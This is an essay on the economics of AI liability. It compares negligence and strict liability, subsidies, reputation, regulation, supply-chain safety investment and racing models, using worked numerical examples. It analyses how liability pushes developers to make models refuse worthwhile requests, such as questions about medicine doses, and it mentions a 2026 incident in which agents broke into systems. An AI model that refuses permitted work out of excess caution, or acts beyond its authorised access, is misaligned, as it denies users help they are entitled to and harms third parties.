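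If the spillover is more than $25 million, even negligence leads to too little deployment, because the seventh block becomes worthwhile for society. Courts sometimes relax the duty of care for such activities. Hylton gives the example of rescue, where an injured rescuer can lose compensation for recklessness but not for mere carelessness. Treating AI developers as generously would be a mistake. With a spillover of $30 million, the seventh block adds $5 million to the net gain. But a developer free of all liability would deploy all seven blocks without care, and the net gain would fall from $255 million under negligence to $120 million.

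### Strict liability with a subsidy

Shavell proposes keeping strict liability and paying for the benefits separately. Suppose a blasting job does $5,000 of harm and brings outsiders $1,000 of benefits. Its price should rise by the $4,000 difference. Strict liability alone raises it by $5,000, and negligence doesn't raise it at all. Strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy raises it by $4,000.

In the deployment example, a subsidy of $12 million a block would lead a strictly liable developer to deploy five blocks, the best number. Any subsidy between $5 million and $15 million a block would have the same effect. Under negligence, a tax of about $8 million a block would achieve the same result.

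Weil also prefers subsidies. He calls letting developers leave harm on others "a poorly targeted implicit subsidy". Under negligence, a careful developer's implicit subsidy equals the residual harm, so it grows with the harm the developer's model does, regardless of how much good the model does. Weil adds that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to grants and other support for AI. If that money already compensates developers for the spillover benefits, negligence compensates them a second time. In the example, a developer that received $12 million a block and faced only negligence would deploy all seven blocks, leaving society $16 million worse off than with five.

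Weil accepts that it could make sense not to charge developers for some of the harm they cause, but only if charging them would reduce spillover benefits by more than it reduced harm, and only if there were no more precise way to reward those benefits. The first condition is too strict. With a $12 million spillover, moving from negligence to strict liability removes two blocks, which cuts harm by $40 million and spillover benefits by only $24 million, so strict liability is better by Weil's test. But those two blocks also earned $20 million after the cost of care, so removing them costs society $4 million overall.

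A rule between negligence and strict liability could remove the need for a subsidy. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* proposes that when neither the injurer nor the victim was careless, courts should divide the loss according to how much each contributed to causing it. A developer that paid for all the harm if careless and 40 percent of it if careful would take care and deploy five blocks. But the share would depend on causation, not on spillover benefits, so it would be 40 percent only by luck. Most bystanders contribute very little to an AI accident, so a careful developer's share would usually be well above 40 percent.

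### Why a general subsidy doesn't stop refusals

Ramakrishnan objects that subsidies and liability affect different decisions. A subsidy for developing or releasing models encourages developers to do more of both, but strict liability also affects how they use training examples and written principles to shape a model's response to each kind of request.

Suppose, using invented figures, that people ask a chatbot a million questions a year about safe doses of common medicines, as in the earlier example. The answers are worth $5 million to these users and cause $2 million of expected harm even if the developer is careful. If the model refused to answer, some customers would cancel, and the developer would lose $500,000. A strictly liable developer makes the model refuse, because it would rather lose $500,000 than pay $2 million. Under negligence, if courts consider the answers reasonable, the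 developer owes no damages and lets the model answer.

A general subsidy doesn't change the developer's decision, since the developer receives it whether or not the model answers. To change it, the government would have to pay at least $1.50 for each answer about doses, and a different amount for each other kind of question. Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would create such a scheme or could run it well. The government could instead reimburse developers after they lose in court, but that would amount to a public compensation scheme for AI injuries, and there would be little reason to make victims sue first.

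Ramakrishnan points out that a programmer may want code that a criminal could also use, and that a strictly liable developer has reason to refuse both. He also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that one of its pupils learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, even though most of the model's pupils are honest. The rule could also influence which markets developers enter. Many users of consumer chatbots have mental health problems, so a developer might prefer to sell equally profitable services to businesses.

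How often a developer has its model refuse depends on how much money the developer loses by refusing. In the example, refusing costs the developer only a tenth of what the answers are worth. If it cost more than 40 percent of their worth, even a strictly liable developer would let the model answer. A hospital that buys a model for questions about medicines would cancel if the model wouldn't answer them, and a developer that charged for each answer would lose the fee. The problem is therefore probably worst for consumer chatbots with a flat fee, because few people choose a subscription for how it handles one kind of question.

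A developer can also make its answers safer. Suppose that for $200,000 it could detect users in distress and respond to them differently, which would cut the expected harm to $200,000. Answering would cost a strictly liable developer $400,000, less than the $500,000 it would lose by refusing. Weil expects this response when developers can reduce risks without losing much of the benefit. Ramakrishnan's objection is strongest when no such precaution exists.

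A negligence rule can also lead developers to refuse. If courts wrongly held the careful developer liable more than a quarter of the time, it would expect to pay more than $500,000 for answering and would refuse. Ramakrishnan accepts that mistaken verdicts and the cost of lawsuits discourage useful answers under negligence too. His remedy is early dismissal of suits that threaten useful abilities, which would in effect let judges subsidize those abilities case by case.

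There is little direct evidence about refusals. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, which contrasts frank advice with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". The passage shows that one developer has considered the problem, but it does not measure how many useful answers the law prevents.

### Strict liability for dangerous abilities only

Supporters of strict liability can avoid much of this objection by applying the rule only to harm from abnormally dangerous abilities. Sending e-mail efficiently wouldn't qualify, even if someone used it to spread malware, but designing new pathogens would. Ramakrishnan replies that the boundary is hard to draw. A model might be able to attack a power company on its own, find flaws in complicated software, or find flaws in simple software. These abilities differ mainly in how much harm each is likely to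 do, and he thinks negligence can take that into account without a boundary.

Ramakrishnan also expects the benefits of releasing models with some dangerous abilities to grow. If many models can already attack computer systems, publishing another may help defenders more than attackers. Suppose releasing such a model would earn its developer $30 million, cause $40 million of harm and prevent $60 million of harm to people who never paid for it. Release would be worth $50 million to society, but a strictly liable developer would lose $10 million and so wouldn't release it. Ramakrishnan cites a 2024 statement by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that security experts generally think publishing security tools does more good than harm. That statement was about tools that people operate, and he says it is still unclear how AI will affect the balance between attack and defence.

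Under Hylton's test, the better liability rule may depend on what the AI can do. Finding software flaws can protect a great many people who aren't the developer's customers, which favours negligence. An ability to design new pathogens could help researchers prepare for outbreaks, but its spillover benefits would have to be enormous to match the harm of a pandemic, so strict liability would probably discourage little worthwhile development.

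### Which benefits and costs really go uncaptured

Some of the benefit that customers get beyond the price of a subscription is not a spillover in Hylton's sense. Someone who would pay $100 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 gets $80 of value that the developer doesn't collect. But that $80 doesn't mean that too few people subscribe. The next potential customer values the chatbot at slightly less than $20, so if $20 just covers the cost of serving that person, including the expected harm, one more subscription would produce no net benefit.

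The value customers get beyond the price they pay matters more when the developer faces an all-or-nothing decision. Shavell gives the example of a railroad that can't charge each passenger the most they would pay because it doesn't know that amount. A new service might benefit a town by more than it earns the railroad. Likewise, a developer might not train a model for a rare disease because the sales wouldn't cover its costs, even if the patients would gain far more than they paid.

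Many other benefits reach the developer indirectly. A patient who gets a better diagnosis pays the doctor, who pays for the tool. The benefits most likely to escape the developer are those that go to strangers or can be copied:

- safer software for people who never used the model
- scientific findings that anyone can use
- independent safety research on published weights
- lower prices from rivals that build on those weights

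Free users are a mixed case, since some become paying customers and their use can help a developer improve its product.

A strictly liable developer also doesn't pay for all the harm it causes, because small losses, untraceable attacks and damage to public trust rarely lead to payment. Suppose again that the spillover benefit is $12 million a block. If 40 percent of the harm led to payment, the developer would expect to pay $8 million a block in damages, which equals the harm minus the spillover benefit. It would take care and deploy five blocks, as it would if anywhere from just over a third to three-quarters of the harm led to payment. Below a third, it would stop taking care.

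The spillover argument against strict liability is therefore strongest for models whose harms are easy to trace but whose benefits are not. A medical chatbot that keeps logs may be an example if its advice also prevents infections among people who never used it. The argument is weakest for abilities whose harms are hard to trace, such as writing convincing fraudulent messages. Nobody has measured the spillovers of frontier models or the harms their developers don't pay for, so any claim about which is larger is a guess.

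*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by a critic of broad liability, notes that many innovative American technologies had limited liability, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches, mobile phone towers and most software. The pattern is suggestive, but the essay doesn't compare these technologies with ones that developed under full liability. Legislators may also have protected them partly because they already looked valuable. Studies of vaccines and medical implants offer a better test, because they compare the same industry before and after the law changed.

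### How fast to deploy while the harms are uncertain

The example assumes that everyone knows the size of the residual harm, but society often has to decide how quickly to adopt a technology while still learning how harmful it is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later, because waiting gives society time to discover the dangers. If potential harm grows with the technology's power, faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption. Firms that don't bear all the harm adopt at the wrong speed, and a single rule for every industry generally can't fully correct this.

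*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2024) shows that the case for delaying AI adoption depends on how people learn about its harms. If they learn mainly by using AI, faster adoption reveals the harms sooner. This argument for faster adoption is stronger when adoption can be reversed.

A two-year version of the deployment example shows how both conclusions can be right. In this version, there are no spillover benefits, and the residual harm has an 80 percent chance of being $10 million a block and a 20 percent chance of being $60 million, for an average of $20 million. The table shows the best number of blocks in the first year, depending on how the true figure becomes known and whether the developer can withdraw blocks in the second year.

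| How the harm becomes known after a year | Blocks can be withdrawn | Blocks can't be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Through research, whatever the developer deploys | 4 | 3 |
| Only if the developer deploys at least five blocks | 5 | 4 |

If research will reveal the harm anyway and deployment is permanent, the fourth block should be deployed later. Deploying it early would gain $5 million on average in the first year, but would carry a one-in-five chance of losing $35 million in the second. If only wide use reveals the harm and the developer can withdraw, the fifth block is worth deploying early. It loses $5 million in the first year, but knowing the true harm is worth $18 million in the second. If deployment is permanent, the developer learns the true harm too late for early deployment to be worth the risk.

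A strictly liable developer that could pay for all the harm would choose these numbers on its own. Under negligence, a careful developer would deploy six blocks in all four cases, unless a court found the release itself negligent. Publishing weights falls in the right-hand column because the developer can't recall them, so the case for caution is strongest there.

What one developer learns from early use spills over to its rivals, regulators and the public. When only wide use can reveal a danger, strict liability without a subsidy could lead developers to wait for someone else to find it. Subsidising trials would correct this more cheaply than weakening liability for every release, especially if the trials were limited to users whose access the developer can withdraw.

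## Reputation and regulation as substitutes for liability

Developers may take care even if no court will make them pay for harm, because customers can abandon a company whose products hurt them and regulators can order precautions. If these pressures already make products safe enough, liability adds little except the cost of lawsuits, which the deployment example has so far left out.

### The case against product liability

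Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, think reputation and regulation can substitute for product liability for many widely sold products. By product liability they mean any liability of a manufacturer to its own customers, including for negligence. They count as its benefits only the safety it adds to what the market and regulators already produce, and the compensation it adds to what insurance already pays.

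Customers can punish a company severely. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 percent to 5 percent in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's American sales fell by 69 percent after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, although a government study later blamed the drivers. Polinsky and Shavell expect such reactions mainly for popular products, because journalists and regulators watch them most closely.

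Several studies have examined what happened when product lawsuits multiplied. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than before. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year to 217. The vaccine stayed the same, but its price rose twenty-fold. A study of cars found that lawsuits had no measurable effect on deaths.

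Polinsky and Shavell weigh these small benefits against legal costs. One survey found that victims receive 46 cents of every dollar defendants pay in the American tort system. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that getting a dollar to a victim costs roughly another dollar.

### Legal costs in the deployment example

In one calculation, Polinsky and Shavell assume that each side's legal costs equal a third of the harm. A careful block in the deployment example causes $20 million of harm, so at that rate strict liability would add about $13.3 million of legal costs if every victim sued.

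Suppose the harm falls on customers who know how dangerous the model is. They will pay $30 million more per block for a model developed with care, so the developer spends the $10 million on care even without the threat of a lawsuit. Customers buy four blocks, which is the best number. Strict liability would then add only legal costs, and the fourth block would no longer be worth selling.

| Who bears the harm | Net gain with no liability ($m) | Negligence ($m) | Strict liability with legal costs ($m) |
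|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who know the risk | 95 | 95 | 50 |
| Customers who don't know the risk, or strangers | −90 | 75 | 50 |

For strangers and uninformed customers, either negligence or strict liability is far better than no liability. Once legal costs are included, negligence does better than strict liability, which reverses the earlier ranking. That result assumes that nobody sues a careful developer. If lawsuits against careful developers cost more than about $4 million a block, strict liability does better again.

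Customers don't need to be perfectly informed for the market to work. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that using liability to make prices reflect the risk is worth the legal costs only if customers underestimate the risk by more than half, or think it more than twice as large as it is. They doubt that customers are this wrong about most popular products. A business that thinks its AI agent is a fifth as dangerous as it is would be well past that threshold.

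Shavell's support for strict liability elsewhere is consistent with this argument because it concerns harm to strangers. A pizza parlour loses business if it poisons its diners, but probably not if its delivery cars hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Polinsky and Shavell therefore consider the case for liability to strangers stronger than the case for liability to customers.

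### Goldberg and Zipursky's reply

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, object that the studies measured only what happened when American courts moved from negligence to strict liability for defective products. None of them measured how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all, which is what abolishing product liability would mean.

They also think Polinsky and Shavell hold liability to a stricter standard than markets and regulators. Markets can react late. For example, defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. Regulators have small budgets and often depend on companies for information. If liability and regulation duplicate each other, that is as much a reason to cut regulation as to cut liability.

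Liability, regulation and reputation also affect one another. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that a lawsuit can uncover facts that journalists report and regulators act on, so removing liability could weaken the other two pressures. The car study found that liability had contributed to several safety improvements and sometimes sped them up, although it had not been necessary for any. In a 1983 interview study, executives of large firms said that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, but gave them little guidance on what to change.

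In reply, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) maintained in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* that the costs of product liability probably exceed its benefits for many products, especially widely sold ones. Goldberg and Zipursky have the stronger argument about abolishing product liability, because nobody has tested abolition. The studies are also of little use for choosing between negligence and strict liability. Courts judge most design defects by a test close to negligence, so the shift to strict liability that the studies measured was smaller than its name suggests. A small effect on safety from that shift is weak evidence of what full strict liability would do.

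### What customers can see

AI customers can judge some kinds of safety quite well. A law firm that uses a model every day learns how often the model cites nonexistent cases, and can switch to a rival. Chatbots are also among the most widely used and closely reported products, and by Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, this should strengthen market pressure on developers to make them safe.

But they also say that discipline weakens when harms are small, rare, slow to appear, hard to trace or concealed. Many AI harms meet at least one of these conditions. A customer can't learn from ordinary use whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and the developer may not know either. The customer also can't see how long the developer tested for it.

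Goldberg and Zipursky object to the aircraft evidence because buyers want aircraft that stay in the air, so the technology that makes a plane useful also makes it safe. Accuracy likewise makes a chatbot both more useful and safer. But an honest customer gains almost nothing when the model refuses to write malware for someone else, and may be annoyed when it refuses a legitimate request by mistake. The market is therefore likely to reward developers much more for accuracy than for preventing misuse.

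Bystanders can't stop buying from a developer that harms them, but its customers may react if they fear similar harm. If a developer's agents break into another company's systems, a hospital using the same agents may worry about its own systems. This gives bystanders some indirect protection, but only when customers face a similar danger. It won't help the victims of an engineered pandemic or of a fraud that uses a cloned voice.

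The aftermath of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents offers a weak test of reputation as a substitute for liability. In mid-August, The Business Times (2026) put the company's annualised revenue above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). At the end of September, Axios (2026) reported almost $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*).

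These figures give no sign that many customers left. But the Axios figure comes from unnamed sources, and the two reports may have measured revenue differently. OpenAI also released a new flagship model in September, so revenue could have risen even if the break-in drove some customers away. A better test, which no published study has done, would compare customers who let agents act on their systems with those who only use the chatbot, before and after the news.

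### Binding rules in late 2026

If reputation protects strangers poorly, regulation would have to provide most of their protection. Aircraft makers and drug companies can't sell a new product until a federal agency has approved it. In late 2026, AI developers didn't need approval from any American or European agency to release a frontier model.

The rules in force concern procedure more than results. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to write their own safety framework, publish and follow it, and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Neither law sets a level of safety that every model must reach.

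Other rules had not yet taken effect. New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Six American technology companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*).

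AI developers were thus more regulated than in 2024, when van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any regulation in the United States. But they were still regulated far less than the makers of aircraft and vaccines, on whose regulation Polinsky and Shavell's argument relies, so liability was much less redundant.

### Four tests for liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compares the two approaches by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer may escape suit, and what each approach costs to run.

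Liability usually makes better use of information than regulation does, because it leaves safety decisions to the developer, which knows more than an agency about its model, the cost of a precaution and the value of a release. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI, because a developer may avoid learning about a danger and sees only its own incidents. An agency that collected reports from every developer could notice patterns that no single developer could see.

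A judgment-proof developer, one that can't pay for all the harm it causes, has too little to lose from a lawsuit over a catastrophe. A developer may also escape suit if victims can't trace an attack to its model. Both problems favour regulation for catastrophes. An agency can order a precaution before anyone is hurt, without knowing who the victims would be.

Liability is normally cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must also visit firms that never cause one. This advantage may disappear for the largest models, since inspecting a handful of developers costs little compared with thousands of lawsuits. Lawsuits are probably still cheaper than inspecting the many businesses that put models into ordinary products.

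No single approach passes all four tests. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), examines how to combine liability and regulation. In his model, firms differ in how dangerous they are, and a regulator that can't tell them apart must set one standard for all. Liability responds to each firm's danger but gives firms too little incentive to take care, because they may escape suit or be unable to pay.

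A hypothetical example illustrates the result. Developers are strictly liable, but only 30 percent of harm leads to payment. Half of all models are less dangerous, causing $50 million of harm per block without care, $20 million with ordinary care and $18 million with extra care. The other half cause $150 million, $60 million and $20 million at the same levels of care. Ordinary care costs $10 million and extra care costs $20 million.

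| Policy | Care for less dangerous models | Care for more dangerous models | Average cost of care and harm ($m per block) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | None | Extra | 45 |
| Regulation alone, ordinary care required | Ordinary | Ordinary | 50 |
| Regulation alone, extra care required | Extra | Extra | 39 |
| Liability, ordinary care required | Ordinary | Extra | 35 |

Regulation alone should require extra care, although this wastes money on the less dangerous models. Adding liability lowers the best standard to ordinary care. That standard stops developers of less dangerous models from taking no care, and liability leads developers of more dangerous models to take more care than the standard requires. Shavell reaches the same general conclusion, that using both is usually best, with a regulatory standard lower than would be best without liability.

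### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to choose, but they would use tort law to fill gaps before and after regulation arrives. Tort cases take years, and because most of them settle, courts seldom get to clarify the law. Liability also depends on each company's own estimate of the danger, and the company that releases a model first may be the one that has most underestimated its risks, a problem they compare to the winner's curse in auctions. A mandatory precaution applies to every company, whatever its estimate.

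Some argue for liability alongside regulation. Courts treat a broken safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so liability raises the cost of breaking rules that inspectors rarely check. Companies may also find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency.

Weil would put liability before regulation. He contrasts AI with climate change, where a tax works well because regulators can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide but courts cannot trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, he expects the danger of a release to be hard to estimate in advance and the resulting harm to be easier to trace, so a court could charge for the harm more accurately than a regulator could tax the risk.

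He also argues that the safety rules most clearly worth having require precautions that liable developers would probably take anyway. This argument is sound where victims can collect. In the example, it holds for the more dangerous models but not for the less dangerous ones, whose developers take no care because they expect to pay for only 30 percent of the harm.

They disagree less in practice than the labels suggest. Weil accepts direct regulation for some problems that lawsuits can't reach, such as how publishing model weights affects competition between developers. He also wants legislatures to establish strict liability, because courts might take too long to do so. His main proposal therefore needs a new statute, as a regulatory agency would, while the negligence law that van der Merwe and colleagues rely on as a stopgap already exists.

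### When compliance should end liability

If a developer follows every rule and its model still hurts someone, the victim can usually sue, unless a legislature has made compliance a complete defence.

In the last example, ending liability for developers that met the ordinary-care standard would be a mistake. Developers with more dangerous models would take only ordinary care, and the average cost would rise from $35 million to $50 million, which is higher than under strict regulation alone. But if the regulator could tell which models were more dangerous and required extra care only for those, liability would not make developers take any more care, and ending it would save the legal costs.

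Compliance is a reasonable defence when an agency has examined the particular product, knows about as much as its maker and has set the best level of care rather than a minimum. Medical devices come closest to meeting these conditions. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks some claims over the design of devices that meet certain Food and Drug Administration requirements. A frontier AI developer that follows a safety framework it wrote itself has no comparable claim to protection.

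Even a well-informed regulator would have to control deployment, because a developer that complies with the rules and owes nothing for the remaining harm deploys its model too widely. A regulatory compliance defence is safer if the agency also approves how widely the developer may release the model, or charges it for the remaining harm.

A legislature could make such a shield expire unless the agency has recently reviewed the standard behind it, so that an outdated standard does not protect developers. It should also deny protection to a developer that withheld test results from the agency, since the agency's approval then rested on incomplete information. A weaker shield could block only punitive damages, leaving a compliant developer liable for the victim's actual losses.

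## Competition, market concentration and racing

Real developers have rivals and usually charge similar customers the same price, whereas the deployment example assumes a developer without rivals that charges each block of customers everything the model is worth to them. Competition affects how much of the cost of liability falls on customers, which firms survive, and how quickly developers release new models.

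### Prices with and without competition

Suppose developers must charge the same price for every block, and strangers bear the harm. If many developers compete, the price falls to their cost, which is $10 million a block under negligence and $30 million under strict liability. A monopolist charges the most profitable price.

| Market | Rule | Price ($m per block) | Blocks sold | Net gain to society ($m) |
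|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Negligence | 10 | 6 | 75 |
| Competitive | Strict liability | 30 | 4 | 95 |
| Monopoly | Negligence | 45 | 3 | 90 |
| Monopoly | Strict liability | 60 | 2 | 75 |

Strict liability does better in the competitive market, as in the original example. A monopolist already sells too little, and strict liability makes it sell even less. Langlais and Li find that a monopolist selling robots sells too few if both it and its users are strictly liable, and may sell too many or too few under other combinations of liability rules. The activity-level argument for strict liability is therefore weaker when developers have market power.

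Prices also depend on whether rivals face the same liability. If every competing developer expects to pay $20 million a block in damages, they all raise their prices without losing customers to each other. If only one expects to pay, it can't raise its price without losing customers to the others.

### Small firms and entry

Some critics argue that strict liability would give big companies a virtual monopoly on AI, because small ones couldn't afford the damages. Lior (2021) rejects this argument in *AI Strict Liability Vis-À-Vis AI Monopolization*. She sees no substantial connection between strict liability and the market concentration already under way, and she thinks insurance could help small firms compete.

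Her first reason is convincing but incomplete. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, traces the danger of concentration to companies that already dominate chips, cloud computing and operating systems. Training a frontier model often costs more than $100 million (Tan 2025, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*), so damages are seldom the first obstacle for a new frontier developer. But strict liability could still increase concentration, especially in markets where small firms build products on other companies' models.

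Insurance has a more complicated effect, because uninsured small firms can have a cost advantage. Suppose the harm from each block comes from a rare $1 billion accident, with a 5 percent chance if the developer takes no care and a 2 percent chance if it does. An uninsured start-up with $50 million can't lose more than that, so it takes no care and expects to pay $2.5 million a block under either rule. An established competitor spends $10 million a block on care, and under strict liability it also expects to pay $20 million in damages. The start-up's cost advantage is therefore $27.5 million a block under strict liability and $7.5 million under negligence.

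Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage, but it could keep out careful start-ups. If an insurer charged a careful start-up 50% more than its expected harm because it had no track record, the start-up's cost would be $40 million a block, compared with $30 million for an established firm that insured itself.

A careful entrant fares better under negligence than under strict liability, because it owes nothing for the residual harm and needs little insurance. However, some precautions cost the same whatever the size of the firm. Suppose safety tests cost $30 million and prevent $10 million of harm in each block. The Hand formula requires them of a developer with four blocks, where they prevent $40 million of harm, but not of an entrant with one. If a court instead expects the entrant to do whatever the largest laboratories do, the entrant has to pay $30 million to prevent $10 million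 of harm, or leave the market. Negligence thus protects small firms only if courts adjust due care to the scale of the danger, and even then victims go uncompensated for the harm that remains.

### One provider and several competing firms

Many businesses build their services on a provider's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses one provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine.

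The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee, adds safety training of its own and decides how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells, before the fee, is:

cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety training and k is the firm's own. The parameter a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b measures the accident costs that training can reduce, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's data suit the firm's business less well than the firm's own data do.

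Tsoy finds that competition leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole.

Suppose there are five firms, their services score 0.5 on Tsoy's scale of similarity from 0 to 1, and β is 1. Under the formulas, the firms then aim for about 50 percent more safety training than would maximise industry profit. This is still about 3 percent less than would be best if the calculation also included what customers gain from the services, but not the harm they suffer in accidents.

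The provider may invest too little in training because its fees capture only part of the benefit to the five firms. If ρ is 0.5 and the provider has the same bargaining power as each firm and charges by the token (a small unit of text), it does only about 18 percent of the training that would be best for the industry. With flat subscriptions it does 25 percent, because they don't discourage firms from using the model as fees per token do. The firms would gain collectively by paying for more training, but each negotiates separately.

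In Tsoy's analysis, a rival provider, or an open-weight model that firms could use instead, lowers fees without reducing the amount of safety training. The alternative changes how the provider and its customers divide the gain, but not the return on extra training.

### Making the provider liable

In the basic version of Tsoy's model, only the firms bear the cost of accidents. An extension makes the provider liable too, and lets it negotiate over each firm's safety training as well as the fee. If the law only divides the existing liability between them, safety and profits stay the same and the provider's fees rise, much as they did with the indemnities discussed earlier.

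New liability has two opposing effects on training. It makes accidents more expensive, which encourages training. But some accidents would happen no matter how much training the provider and firms did, and paying for those reduces sales and the profit from better training.

A developer's incentive to train is proportional to the accident costs that training can reduce multiplied by the potential margin on each sale. If new liability raises those costs by 40 percent, and the part of the liability that training cannot reduce cuts the margin by 20 percent, the incentive rises by 12 percent (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12). If the margin fell by 40 percent instead, the incentive would fall by 16 percent. New liability is therefore most useful for accidents that training can prevent.

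These results don't apply to catastrophes, which Tsoy deliberately leaves out. The model covers smaller errors, such as toxic remarks, that become predictably rarer as developers add training data. It also assumes that the firms are alike and adopting AI doesn't let one drive out the others. Since customers are more willing to pay for accuracy than for preventing misuse, fees give the provider even less incentive to prevent catastrophes.

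### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study one general-purpose developer and one specialist that adapts its model. The developer chooses a safety level, and the specialist can then raise it. Revenue equals the final safety level, and each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The two agree on how to divide the revenue before either invests.

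The table applies their formulas to an equal split of revenue.

| Legal minimum | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum safety level of 0.49, just below what the developer and the specialist would have reached without it, reduces safety because the developer stops investing, knowing that the specialist will have to meet the minimum alone. Minimums for both sides double the final safety level and raise both profits. Each side wants the other to invest more, and the rule makes their promises to do so credible.

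Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to the way Laufer and colleagues model costs, competition and bargaining. Timing probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer's share of revenue is already fixed when it chooses its safety level, so the specialist bears the cost of the missing safety. In Tsoy's model, the fee is set after the provider chooses its safety level, so a provider that neglects safety gets a lower fee.

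A negligence rule that applied only to deployers could have the same effect as the weak minimum, because a deployer would have to meet due care no matter how little the developer had done. This is most likely when the developer already has a long fixed-price contract. Applying negligence to both developers and deployers would correspond to the last row of the table.

### Racing models with and without liability

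The models of supply chains leave out the race to release an AI system first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the best-known early model of an AI race in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, several competitors each choose how safe to be, and safety slows them down. The winner is the competitor with the highest score, which depends on its capability and how much safety it has sacrificed. If the winner has sacrificed safety, there may be a disaster, but nobody in the model pays damages. Each competitor improves its chances of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to do the same.

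Later models added private penalties that resemble liability. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers move faster but bear the risk of disaster themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), customers may discover that a developer has ignored safety and refuse its products, so it earns nothing from them in that round.

Tan models liability explicitly. Suppose deploying a very powerful system costs $50 billion and has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of two rivals $500 billion. The first to deploy gets the whole prize. If a developer expects its rival to deploy anyway, waiting doesn't protect it from the catastrophe, so the expected loss doesn't affect its choice. It deploys as soon as the prize is worth $56 billion. If both rivals' losses are counted, the developers should wait until the prize is worth $167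 billion.

This result depends on the rival deploying regardless of what the developer does. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which rivals choose before the race begins and can sustain cooperation if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) similarly find that a high risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing, although hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. It also reports that, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), dividing an industry among more developers shifts resources towards speed. Protecting entrants could therefore make racing worse.

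Liability changes the decision in Tan's model because only the developer that deploys has to pay. A $250 billion penalty if the system fails raises the threshold from $56 billion to $83 billion. A $1 trillion penalty, twice each rival's loss, raises it to the best level, $167 billion. Ordinary damages of $500 billion paid to the rival would work equally well, because after a failure the developer that deployed would lose $500 billion more and the one that waited would lose $500 billion less.

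Nobody could collect damages after the worst catastrophes, so Tan proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Under his formula, a developer pays only if the system fails, so a deposit it was certain to lose could be much smaller. In this example it would be $100 billion, which is still more than most developers could raise. Tan accepts that full deposits are impractical and that a developer might willingly lose a smaller one to win the whole prize. He would therefore also require winners to share the prize with their rivals.

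### When only one developer has to pay

Suppose two developers can each release a model carefully or rush it. A careful release causes $5 million of expected harm to strangers, and a rushed one causes $45 million. If both are careful, each earns $50 million. If only one rushes, it earns $80 million and the other earns $20 million. If both rush, each earns $40 million after paying for the extra speed. Most races have smaller prizes than this one, and rivals differ in how much they expect to pay in damages.

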